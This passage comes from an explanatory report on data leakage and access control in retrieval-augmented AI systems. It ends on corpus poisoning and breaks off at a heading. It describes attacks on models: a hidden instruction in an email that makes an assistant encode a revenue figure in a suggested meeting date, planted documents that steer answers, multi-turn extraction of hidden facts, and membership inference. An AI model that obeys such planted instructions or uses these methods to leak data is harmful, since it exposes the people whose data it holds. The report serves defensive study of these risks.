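The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a store of company emails contains the sentence "The door code for the archive is 7305", and a user types everything but the code. For simplicity, treat the code as one token. The model has never seen it and gives each of the 10,000 possible codes a probability of 0.0001. Let λ = 0.3, *t* = 1 and *k* = 3, with neighbours at distances 1, 5 and 6, of which only the closest holds the code. Its share of the vote is

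e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 0.368 / 0.377 ≈ 0.976,

and the probability of the code becomes

0.3 × 0.976 + 0.7 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.293.

That is over 4,000 times the probability of any code outside the neighbours, although the store supplies only 30% of the mixture. A system that always picks the most likely token would print 7305 every time.

Retrieving other records along with the secret can make the model less likely to reveal it. If ten more entries were equally close and each held a different code, the secret's share of the vote would fall to about 1/11 and its final probability to 2.7%. Huang and colleagues saw both effects in their tests. Increasing either λ or *k* improved predictions, but a larger λ increased leakage while a larger *k* reduced it.

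### A private store that anyone can query

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small public model, and treated about 500,000 Enron emails as the private data. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the emails, left another unchanged, and tested each with and without a retrieval store of the same emails. An attacker with ordinary query access tried to recover personal identifiers (phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses) and whole emails. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

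| Configuration | Perplexity on private emails | Identifiers recovered | Texts largely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no private data | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with private store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with private store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store leaks more than private fine-tuning. The two middle rows support this only in part. The store leaked seven more identifiers than fine-tuning, five of them web addresses, but fewer whole texts. The clearest result is that using both together leaked the most identifiers and the most whole texts. The experiment also let every user search the entire store, which a company could prevent. It therefore shows that moving secrets into a store gives little protection by itself, but it does not test a store that checks permissions.

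Cleaning the data worked well against identifier theft. The researchers replaced every identifier in the store and in the fine-tuning text with a random public one of the same type. The number of identifiers the attacker recovered fell from 54 to zero, while perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. The cleaning had to cover the model that reads the user's query, because that model also supplies *p*(model). When they left that model uncleaned, the attacker still recovered between 16 and 23 identifiers, depending on how they had cleaned the rest.

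Software can find phone numbers by their pattern, but it can't find a merger plan that way. To protect whole texts, Huang and colleagues tried pairing the fine-tuned model with a store of public text. Reconstructions fell only from 656 to 561, and perplexity rose to 21.46, which is worse than the fine-tuned model without any store. Another combination cut reconstructions to 54, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the untouched public model, which leaks nothing.

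### Does retrieval protect the training data?

Zeng and colleagues asked the same question about ordinary RAG and found that RAG exposed data in the retrieval store but made the model less likely to repeat its training data.

They first attacked the store, sending 250 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo connected to a collection of Enron emails. Of the answers, 116 repeated at least 20 tokens word for word from the emails. *LeakDojo* (2026) measures leakage from stores connected to newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

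To test how much training data leaks, they returned to GPT-Neo-1.3B and compared the leakage when different kinds of text were added to the input. They used the 1,000 document openings described above, as well as 5,000 prompts to look for identifiers.

| Added to the input | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Texts reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
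| 50 random tokens | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

The number of email addresses leaked from the weights fell from 245 to 2, but the last row shows that when the store itself held emails, the model also gave out 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses from the store. Total leakage from the weights fell from 306 identifiers to 42, but the store added 151, so the people who wrote the stored emails were now the most exposed.

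Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on what it memorised when it is given retrieved text. Khaderi and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts in a conversation. They took three larger open models (GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B) that had also trained on the Enron emails, and connected them to a Wikipedia store that contained none of the target addresses or phone numbers. An attacker then held ten-turn conversations with each model, 200 for each setting and random seed.

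The researchers counted an item as leaked only if it was missing from the model's input when the model produced it. This matters because the attacker's first message contained real email headers. In the main experiment, 29% to 53% of apparent leaks were already in the input, and a simpler count would have included them as memorised data.

Retrieval cut leakage by 74% to 83% when the application cleared the conversation after every turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history, as a chatbot normally does. For GPT-J-6B, retrieval lowered the average number of leaked items per conversation from 0.51 to 0.13 with cleared history, but only from 0.91 to 0.64 with full history. Keeping even one previous turn raised leakage to about the full-history level.

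Khaderi and colleagues then replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia passages of the same length. With cleared history, the random passages produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction, so most of the protection came from having extra text in the input, regardless of its content. With full history, they produced 47% to 78% of the reduction, but the results were too noisy to separate the effect of adding text from the effect of its content.

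Some of the counted addresses may have been guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a last name and the company's domain. The main findings held after the researchers removed addresses that the model could have built from names in its input or reply. The models are also older base models, without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The researchers needed models with public training data, so it remains unknown how much today's commercial assistants would leak under the same attack. A privacy test that sends a single question could still miss much of what a longer conversation would leak.

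Retrieval therefore does not make a memorised secret safe. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, analysed 43 publications and write that retrieval "reshapes rather than reduces risk". This is partly because a RAG system handles the same data in several places. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers and distinguish five kinds of leakage, four from data moving through the system and one from what users type. A company that protects its database but not the passages fetched from it has addressed only one of these five kinds.

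### Who may use a fine-tuned model?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on all its internal files and gives it to every employee. Bob can't open the company's pay policy, but he can ask the model about it. The model may paraphrase the policy without repeating any of its sentences, so a test for memorised text would miss the leak. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in the Microsoft paper *Position* that the usual defences cannot reliably prevent this. An output filter can check for card numbers or medical terms, but it cannot determine whether an answer came from a document that Bob isn't allowed to read.

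Differential privacy offers a formal limit. A training method *A* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With a small ε, one record can hardly change the model, but the noise this requires makes the model less useful. Company secrets are also rarely confined to a single record. For a group of *g* related records, the bound weakens to e^(*g*ε). With ε = 1, one document can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten documents about the same project can change it by a factor of up to 22,000. Bhatt and colleagues consider the method unworkable for protecting such groups.

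They propose a stricter rule: a company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the fine-tuning data. The rule holds however much the model memorises, since everyone who can question the model could already open its sources. To apply it, the company needs each document's access control list, the record of which users or groups may read it. Take three employees and four documents:

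| | Handbook | Design notes | Test results | Pay policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Carol | yes | no | no | yes |

A graph of the table has a dot for each person and each document, and a line between a person and a document wherever the table has a "yes". A set of people and a set of documents form a biclique if a line connects every person in the first set to every document in the second. Each biclique corresponds to a model that the company may build. The four below are maximal, which means that adding any other person or document would break this rule.

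| People who may use the model | Documents it may learn from | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Handbook | 3 |
| Alice, Bob | Handbook, design notes, test results | 6 |
| Alice, Carol | Handbook, pay policy | 4 |
| Alice | All four | 4 |

If everyone is to use the model, it can learn only from the handbook, but training it on all the documents would restrict it to Alice. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the biclique with the most lines, here the model for Alice and Bob. Finding it in a large company can be slow because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore use a shortcut. The software takes each distinct access list as a candidate group, collects all documents that everyone in the group may read, and adds any other user who may read them all. In the example, the list for the design notes contains Alice and Bob. The software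 adds the handbook and the test results and finds that Carol cannot join, which gives the best answer. Microsoft offers a solution based on this idea in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's own data.

The guarantee depends on correct access lists, and those lists change. If Bob moves to another team and loses access to the design notes, he must also lose access to the model, or the company must train a new one without the notes. Bhatt and colleagues leave the handling of lists that change or contain mistakes to future work. A retrieval store can apply the change at the next question if its retrieval component checks permissions each time.

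Fine-tuning still has advantages. Bhatt and colleagues argue that it embeds a company's specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does, and it shortens the input for each question. A company could reasonably fine-tune a model on templates and house style, which a whole group may see, and keep pay records and deal terms in a retrieval store.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Keeping sensitive data out of the weights and in a store, an idea that RETRO did not realise, has since become a research programme. *SILO Language Models* (2023) applied it to copyright by training the weights only on text with permissive licences and putting riskier text in a store, which the model consulted through the nearest-neighbour method. An author who objects can have a text removed from the store, and the operator can trace predictions back to individual sentences. The weights alone did poorly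 on subjects that the licensed text did not cover. Adding the store closed much of the gap with Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and in some cases SILO did better than Pythia.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a design in which data owners train separate modules on their own data, and an operator can include or leave out each module when running the combined model. The operator can therefore remove an owner's whole contribution, but not a single document. While a module is in use, its weights can leak training data like any other model weights.

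A third approach is to try to keep the model from learning specific facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up such facts in a database. From a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model should learn that people have birthplaces and how English expresses this, but it should get "Ajaccio" from the database.

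1. A smaller model marks the facts in the training text and turns each into a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. A Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens gave 54.6 million entries.
2. The software inserts a lookup call into the text before each value.
3. During training, the model is scored on how well it predicts the ordinary words and the lookup calls, but not the values.

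If *M* is the set of positions that hold looked-up values, the quantity that training minimises is

*L* = − sum over *t* not in *M* of log *p*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens).

Because training does not reward the model for predicting "Ajaccio" itself, it does little to make the model memorise the name. When the trained model needs a fact, it writes a lookup call, receives the value and continues.

In a test of generated biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of the claims made by a lookup model with 382 million parameters. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training data, and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion, using a benchmark about invented authors and removing the database entries for 5% of the data. Without retraining, the model became statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned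 about those authors, and it lost no ability elsewhere.

However, the weights still held some facts. With the database switched off, the same 382-million-parameter model completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a sentence that describes someone as "an Indian ..." has only a few likely endings. Masking the values therefore reduced memorisation but did not clearly end it.

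The method also takes more work to prepare and more computation to run, because someone must annotate the whole training collection and every lookup adds tokens. It suits facts that fit into one entry, not long documents such as a ten-page policy. In a comparison using a GPT-2-sized model, ordinary RAG completed 75.8% of the short statements and the lookup model completed 58.7%, though RAG did worse on the biographies.

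*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor, removes some of these limits. The model emits a single marker token instead of writing its query as text, and the system uses the model's internal state at that point as the search vector. Each lookup adds one generation step plus the length of the retrieved text. The database can hold free-form phrases, each linked to its source document, and the largest database had about 2.2 billion phrases. A model with 360 million parameters predicted text better than a similar model trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results make the approach more practical, but the tests measured knowledge and prediction and did not include an attacker trying to extract private data.

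Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion more closely. They removed facts from the databases of a lookup model, including every entry that stated the same fact under another name, then asked about each fact with retrieval on and with it off. A correct answer with retrieval off would have to come from the weights, while a correct answer only with retrieval on would come from what was left in the database.

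Across 12,228 such tests, the weights returned the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. This is far lower than the 38.5% in the earlier test might suggest, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, and neither used a determined extraction attack like the one Zeng and colleagues ran. With retrieval on, the model returned the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database and in 13.6% with one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with closely related entries. With that second database, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions correctly before deletion, so it kept roughly two fifths of its accuracy.

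The answers that survived deletion came from related records. If an administrator deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of its government still reveals that it is Washington, D.C. A company that deletes an employee's home address could face the same problem if a delivery note in the store still contains it. Removing a fact requires finding every record that reveals it.

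## How can the retrieval component decide what the model may see?

A retrieval store can show a record to one user and hide it from another only if some software checks who is asking. The usual design gives this job to the retrieval component and gives the model no database password. The model sends a request, and the component works out what the user may read and returns only that. In a company assistant, the steps are as follows.

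1. An employee signs in, and the company's login system issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies her. The application passes the token straight to the retrieval component, so the model never handles it.
2. The model writes a tool call containing a search phrase or the name of a stored query.
3. The component verifies the token and looks up the employee's roles and groups.
4. It runs a limited query, using database credentials that the model doesn't have.
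5. It removes any fields she may not see and passes the rest to the model.

Text in a planted email can change what the model requests, but not whose permissions the retrieval component applies. Hardy's compiler couldn't indicate whose authority it was using for a file, whereas here the token determines that for every request. An attacker can still use an injection to steal anything the employee is allowed to read, as in EchoLeak, and the documents she is allowed to read can still contain falsehoods or planted instructions.

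In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this design in OGX, an open-source framework for building agents. They assume that the model may leak anything in its input, so every check must happen before the input is assembled. Their store held 300 synthetic documents from three departments, and the attackers were users from one department requesting another's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of these requests returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the checks, none did. The high figure is expected, because a search that ignores ownership returns the passages that best match the request. Another 90 requests tried to get around the rules, for example by impersonating someone with a different role. Between 62% and 80% of these obtained forbidden passages without the checks, and none did with them, because the permission check doesn't depend on how a request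 is worded.

The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model's answer took several seconds. The checks have to run on a machine that the user doesn't control. When Arceo and Narsing put the agent loop on the user's side, the checks still blocked every attack, but a modified program could have skipped them and called the unprotected search. Moving the loop to the server prevented this but made each answer about three seconds slower.

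### Why not let the model apply the rules?

*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorisation should be deterministic, meaning the same request from the same person always gets the same decision. It therefore argues against skipping the component and describing the access rules in the system message instead.

Tests support the argument. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit verification step reduced how often models wrongly granted access, but that longer and more complex policies made every system they tested less reliable. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 86.1% of the tests on 12 tasks that required it to establish permission before reading something, and passed all of them when given a checklist. With only 12 tasks, the 95% interval for the score without the checklist runs from 67% to 100%.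 The perfect score depends on the model following the checklist, which an attacker may try to prevent through text the model reads.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) compares the places where a developer could put such a rule. In the experiment, mem0, a memory store for agents, contained revoked records. When the store returned these records, agents chose the unsafe action in 42.1% of 810 trials. A defence in the prompt lowered this rate only to 36.0%, and one on the output lowered it to 17.2%. A filter that removed revoked records before the model read them lowered it to zero.

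### A payroll question

Suppose Dana leads a team of five. She plans its budget, so she is allowed to know the team's average salary, but not what any one person earns. She asks the company's assistant for the average. The payroll table has a row for each employee, with columns for name, team, salary and bank account.

The simplest tool lets the model write any SQL query and runs it under an account with full rights. An injection could then expose everyone's bank details or raise somebody's salary. A read-only role would prevent the salary change but not the exposure of bank details.

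With row-level security, an administrator stores a policy for a table in the database, for instance that users see only the rows for their own team, and the database applies it to every query on that table. If the model's query omits the filter for Dana's team, the result still covers only five people. But the policy restricts only rows, so the model can still read those five people's salaries and bank accounts. The administrator can revoke the right to read the bank-account column. Revoking it for the salary column would also block the average, because an account can't average a column it has no right to read.

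A query template avoids this problem. The developer writes the query in advance:

`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll WHERE team = [team from the login]`

The model can only name the template. The component takes the team from Dana's token, runs the query, and returns a single number. This parameterised query works here because the developer, not the model, has fixed its structure.

| Arrangement | What the model writes | What an injection could obtain |
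|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL, full rights | The whole query | Every row and column, and the power to change them |
| Free-form SQL, read-only role | The whole query | Every row and column the role may read |
| Read-only role with row-level security | The whole query | Individual salaries in Dana's team |
| Query template | The template's name | The team's average |

Templates answer only questions that a developer foresaw. If Dana wants to know how her team's average has changed since last year, someone has to write another template. A company could reasonably use templates for payroll and allow free-form SQL on less sensitive tables where questions vary more, with a read-only role and row-level security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly divides least privilege into several limits, including which tools the model can see, which arguments it may use,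 and how much of a tool's output it receives.

Row-level security also depends on identifying the user correctly. Some applications keep the user's name in a session variable that a free-form query could overwrite, which would let the model run queries as another user. By default, the PostgreSQL database exempts a table's owner from the table's row-level policies, so they don't restrict an assistant that logs in as the owner.

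### Checking permissions during the search or after it

Document search raises a further question, because the component can check permissions at different points. For a query *q* from user *u*, Arceo and Narsing define the permitted result as

{ *d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit },

where θ is a minimum relevance score and *P* is the access policy. A component can apply both conditions during the search, so that only permitted documents compete for a place in the results. Or it can find the most relevant documents in the whole store and then discard the forbidden ones.

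Discarding them afterwards may leave too few results. To get *k* passages, a component therefore usually fetches more, say α*k*. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the condition under which this is still not enough: the user may not see a share of the fetched passages greater than

1 − 1/α.

With *k* = 5 and α = 5, the component fetches 25 passages and can lose 20 of them, or 80%, and still have five left. If Dana asks about salaries, nearly all of the closest passages may come from personnel files that she can't open. The share of forbidden documents in the whole store is then a poor guide to how many passages will be lost, because those documents cluster around the topics of such questions.

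Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with the same fivefold margin. Recall@5, the share of the passages a search should find that appear in its top five results, was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store. It fell to 0.100 with 1,000 chunks, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The late filter exposed no secrets, but at that size the system was almost useless for legitimate questions. Databases that filter during the search don't have this problem.

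If an administrator withdraws Bob's access to a file, a filter inside the index may keep using his old permissions until the change reaches the index. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes how a check after the search can consult the authoritative record of permissions. A component can do both, since rechecking a handful of results takes little time. OGX, for example, filters after the search even when the database has already filtered.

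*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for RAG, reports a much worse figure for late checks. Fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. The figure comes from a paper by Namboothiri, who argues for "authorization-first retrieval", in which permissions define which documents the search may consider.

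The figure seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing, whose late filter let nothing through, most likely because the two tests count different events. A forbidden passage can appear in the search results but be filtered out before the model's input is complete. The passage has still been exposed if, in between, another model ranks the results or the system writes them to a log. The 86.1% is therefore a reason to filter early, but it doesn't show that a late filter gives the model forbidden text in that share of queries.

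The survey also credits database-level rules with reducing leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero. That result comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which tested two designs with 1,000 queries each. The first design searched the vectors and then checked permissions in application code, where the researchers simulated programming errors. It leaked in two queries (0.2%). The second did both steps in a single PostgreSQL query and never leaked. If both designs were equally prone to leaking, both leaks would occur in the first design about a quarter of the time. The 0.2% also depends on how often the simulated errors occurred.

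The survey describes the successful design as row-level security in the database engine. But the example query in Budigi and Sirigiri's paper checks permissions with an ordinary condition, which the application has to include each time. A developer who forgot it would still leak data. A stored policy would prevent that mistake, which is a better argument for row-level security than the experiment is. The paper's speed measurements are more informative. With a date filter added, the median search took 9.63 milliseconds in the split design and 0.75 milliseconds in the single query, so filtering early need not make searches slower.

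### Wrong and missing labels

All these filters depend on the metadata attached to each document being correct. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their guarantee assumes that the login system identifies users correctly, that every document has the right owner from the moment it enters the store, and that the database applies the filters it receives.

Liu and colleagues removed the access label from 12.5% of documents in a system that "fails open", which means it treats an unlabelled document as available to everyone. Models had copied no protected text word for word when the labels were complete, but they now did so at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%, so nearly every missing label led to a leak. A system that fails closed would withhold the unlabelled documents, which would protect their text but also cause users to lose some legitimate results.

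Failing closed doesn't help when a label is present but wrong. If someone marks the pay policy as readable by all staff, the component will retrieve it for any of them. The survey reports that some defences for stores with linked records still leaked data when 5% to 10% of labels were randomly wrong. Links make these errors more serious because one mislabelled record can lead the search to others.

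Companies with millions of unlabelled files may want a model to infer who should read each one. The evidence that this works is weak so far. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-driven role filter that scored 0.89 on F1, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken detections. Another filter caught only 74% of confidential cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

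### Everyone who will read the answer

Even with perfect labels, checking only the permissions of the person who asks is not always enough. Bhatt and colleagues show this with an email assistant that can search Alice's mailbox. Bob can email Alice but can't read her mailbox.

1. Bob sends Alice an email proposing a meeting. Hidden text tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue and to encode the number in the date it suggests.
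2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The retrieval component searches her mailbox, using both her request and Bob's email, and finds that the revenue is $7 million. Alice may read this, so the permission check succeeds.
4. The draft suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it.

Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate how the attack works but don't measure how often it succeeds. The attack is hard to stop by inspecting text. Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same revenue figure, so the request alone isn't suspicious, and a filter looking for financial data would find only a date. Human approval fails too, because the person approving the message can't see the code.

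Bhatt and colleagues propose that the component check everyone involved in the interaction. If *V* is the set of people who will read the output and *A*(*d*) is the set who may read document *d*, the component may retrieve *d* only if *V* ⊆ *A*(*d*), meaning that every reader is on the document's access list. Take three documents in Alice's account:

| Document | Access list | Alice asks for herself | Reply to Bob | Reply to Bob, copied to Carol |
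|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting schedule | Alice, Bob, Carol | yes | yes | yes |
| Draft contract | Alice, Bob | yes | yes | no |
| Revenue forecast | Alice | yes | no | no |

When Alice replies to Bob, the revenue forecast never enters the model's input, so even a clever hidden instruction cannot make the model encode it in the reply. Adding Carol to the reply also removes the draft contract. Each added reader can remove documents from the available set but cannot add any.

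Sometimes Alice will want to tell Bob the revenue forecast. Bhatt and colleagues would ask for her explicit consent if she is reviewing the draft, and exclude the document if the assistant sends mail by itself. A consent request that named the forecast would also alert her to an attack, because a reply about a meeting shouldn't include it. The same rule applies to a shared document, where the component has to check everyone who can read the text the assistant is editing.

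*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), by an independent researcher, applies this rule to an agent's long-term memory. Each memory records who was present when the agent learned it, and the agent may use it only if everyone in the current conversation was present then or has since received permission. If the system can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public memories.

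Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. An ordinary search by relevance put forbidden memories into 82% of the inputs it assembled. Two systems that followed the rule put none into 200,000 inputs. That follows from their design, so the more useful result is how much legitimate information the agents could still find. Their Recall@5 was 0.972, against 0.674 for the ordinary search, because memories about other people no longer took up places in the results. Giving each conversation a separate memory was also safe but reached only 0.740, since the agent then couldn't remind Bob of something it had learned in a group that included him.

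In this test, filtering after the search worked just as well as filtering first. The search fetched 20 memories, and at most eight memories about other people could take up those places. This fits the formula above, under which filtering after the search fails only when forbidden items crowd out permitted ones.

Summaries need labels too. If an agent combines the meeting schedule with the draft contract, only Alice and Bob should see the result, because only they may read both. Liu's systems give such a summary the intersection of its sources' access lists. They still depend on identifying people correctly. If the system mistakes an outsider's address for Carol's, it will apply Carol's permissions to the outsider.

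The rule makes an assistant less helpful in large groups and in mail to outsiders, who can open few of a company's files. Current products often don't apply it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, agents in shared workspaces typically check permissions when they retrieve data but not when they show the answer to a group. A shared channel also keeps its history, so someone who joins later may read an answer the agent wrote for a smaller audience.

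### What an authorised user can still learn

A permission check does not limit what people learn from data they are allowed to query. A publisher might want to let subscribers ask questions about its books without letting them copy the text, and a clinic might want to allow general questions about its records without revealing who its patients are. Research has paid little attention to attackers with authorised access. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 16 considered such an attacker, and 11 let an attacker adapt over several queries.

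**Repeated questions.** Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment on documents that users could ask about but not quote. A guard removed any eight-word sequence that matched the source, and the model, Qwen3-8B, never reproduced 20 consecutive tokens. An attacker then asked three questions about each document, adapting each one to the system's previous response, and recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three. The guard stopped the model from copying sentences, but the model could still state the facts in other words. Withholding passages that match a question only loosely also reduces copying, but in one test the survey cites, it cut an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

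**Membership inference.** The existence of a record can itself be secret. For example, anyone who learns that a clinic's store contains a person's file also learns that the person is a patient. An attacker can describe the suspected record and look for signs that the answer draws on it, such as details that the question didn't include. In a study cited by the survey, such an attack was correct in 70.2% of cases. If half of the tested records were in the store, guessing would have been correct in 50%. The attack is too unreliable to prove that one person is a patient, but it could help an attacker who has other evidence.

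An attacker can reconstruct much of a text from its embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it. This requires access to the stored vectors, so the threat comes more from a hosting company or a thief with a backup than from someone typing questions. In one test, Vec2Text, a program trained to turn vectors back into text, scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original. Deleting a document may not remove the risk, because some indexes keep its vector, marked as deleted, until someone rebuilds them. In another test, text recovered from such vectors scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, an overlap measure from 0 to 1. The score on clinical notes was only 0.009, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to a decoder that handled medical language poorly, so a better attacker might recover more.

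**Inference across records.** Several harmless answers can reveal a secret together. Dana's template returns only averages. Suppose it gives €52,000 for her team of five, and €50,500 after Tom leaves. Tom's salary was

5 × €52,000 − 4 × €50,500 = €58,000.

Each answer obeyed the rules, and no check that looks at one request at a time would detect the problem. Documents have the same problem, because an access list on one record can't protect a fact that other records imply. In Raeesi and Roed's deletion tests, related entries still revealed some deleted facts.

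### Differential privacy and encrypted retrieval

Differential privacy, which the previous section applied to training, can also limit what a user learns from combining answers. The component adds random noise to each answer, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. For Dana's average, suppose the company treats all salaries as lying between €20,000 and €120,000. Changing one of *n* salaries can then move the average by at most €100,000/*n*. A standard method adds noise whose average size is

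€100,000 / (*n*ε).

With ε = 1 and a team of five, the typical error is €20,000, which makes an average of €52,000 useless for planning a budget. With 5,000 employees, the typical error is €20. The method works well for statistics about many people but badly when the answer depends on a few records, as it usually does in document search.

Each additional answer also weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10. Private-RAG, one of the systems in the survey, tracks the loss of protection separately for each document. It answered hundreds of queries at a total ε of about 10, where simple accounting would have required about 1,000. However, it permanently removes a document from the search once that document reaches its limit, so the most useful documents are likely to disappear first.

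Encryption can protect the stored vectors from the hosting company or a thief. Distance-preserving encryption changes the vectors but keeps the distances between them, so the host can search them without holding the originals, though it can still tell which documents resemble each other. Other systems hide the path a search takes through the index, because a host that watches many searches can learn how the documents are connected.

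Liu and colleagues collected these measurements from separate papers:

| Technique | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private store | Membership inference falls from 70.2% to 53.6% accuracy | Task accuracy falls by 2.6% |
| Differentially private text generation, ε of 0.01 to 0.05 | A very strict formal limit | The model's predictions break down |
| Private-RAG | Total ε of about 10 over hundreds of queries | Documents drop out of the search |
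| Distance-preserving encryption | Text recovery falls from 83 to 12 BLEU | Reveals which documents are similar |
| Hidden search paths | Recovered links between documents fall from 18.3% to 6.8% | The search misses more relevant passages |

The rows aren't comparable, since each paper used its own data and attack. The results may also overstate how well the defences work. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, and researchers nearly always tested their defences against attacks they had built themselves.

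The drawbacks of the private store in the first row look small enough to justify using it where membership is sensitive, if its result holds against stronger attacks. Encrypting the vectors makes sense for a company that doesn't trust its host, but it doesn't protect against the subscriber with three questions, because the component has to give the model readable passages before the model can answer.

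## How do planted documents get retrieved and change the answer?

Permission checks control who may read a document, but they don't verify that its content is true. Suppose Alice, who works in accounts, asks the company's assistant which bank account a supplier uses. The retrieval component finds ten passages she is allowed to read, including one from an email in which a fraudster, posing as the supplier, announces a new account number. If the assistant repeats that number, Alice may pay the fraudster. This is an example of corpus poisoning, which means adding text to a retrieval store so that a system later gives a wrong answer.

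The fraudster's email could instruct the model to give the new number, which would make it an injection, or it could just state the number as fact. Training or a filter may stop the instruction, because an order addressed to an AI system is out of place in a supplier's email. But removing every such order would still leave the false number in the email. The false number has the same form as a true one, and the model is meant to use such facts in its answers.

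A BBC journalist showed that changing a chatbot's answer can take little effort. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a blog post of invented facts that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated as true. According to Futurism, the journalist, Germain, had written about his own talent for eating hot dogs, and the chatbots were repeating his claims less than 24 hours later. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them as true. Other chatbots occasionally noted that the post might be a joke, but seemed to stop doing so after Germain added a line stating that it was not satire. Few other pages probably covered the subject, so the chatbots probably had nothing to compare his post with.

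### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Let *Q* be the question, *P* the planted passage and *R* the false answer.

- Retrieval condition: *P* is among the *k* passages in the store that score highest for similarity to *Q*.
- Generation condition: the model answers *Q* with *R* after reading *P*.

The attacker can test the second condition by giving a model only *P*, since a passage that produces the attacker's intended answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

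Similarity search makes the first condition easier to meet than the size of the store suggests. Let *s*ₖ be the score of the *k*th best genuine passage. A single planted passage enters the results if

similarity(*Q*, *P*) > *s*ₖ.

Suppose the ten best genuine passages about the supplier score between 0.82 and 0.70. The fraudster's email only has to score slightly above 0.70 to displace one of them. Adding another million documents about holiday rules or office repairs would not raise that threshold, because they would score lower. The fraudster can also write the email to match the exact question Alice is likely to ask, which gives it an advantage over genuine passages written as part of invoices and contracts.

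Zou and colleagues built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer. An attacker can use the question itself as the matching part, because no text is more similar to it, and so needs no access to the retrieval component. Passages that did only one of these jobs rarely worked. When the researchers planted only the matching part, the search always returned it, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions. The search never returned text optimised only to control the model, and the rate was 2%.

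### The PoisonedRAG experiment

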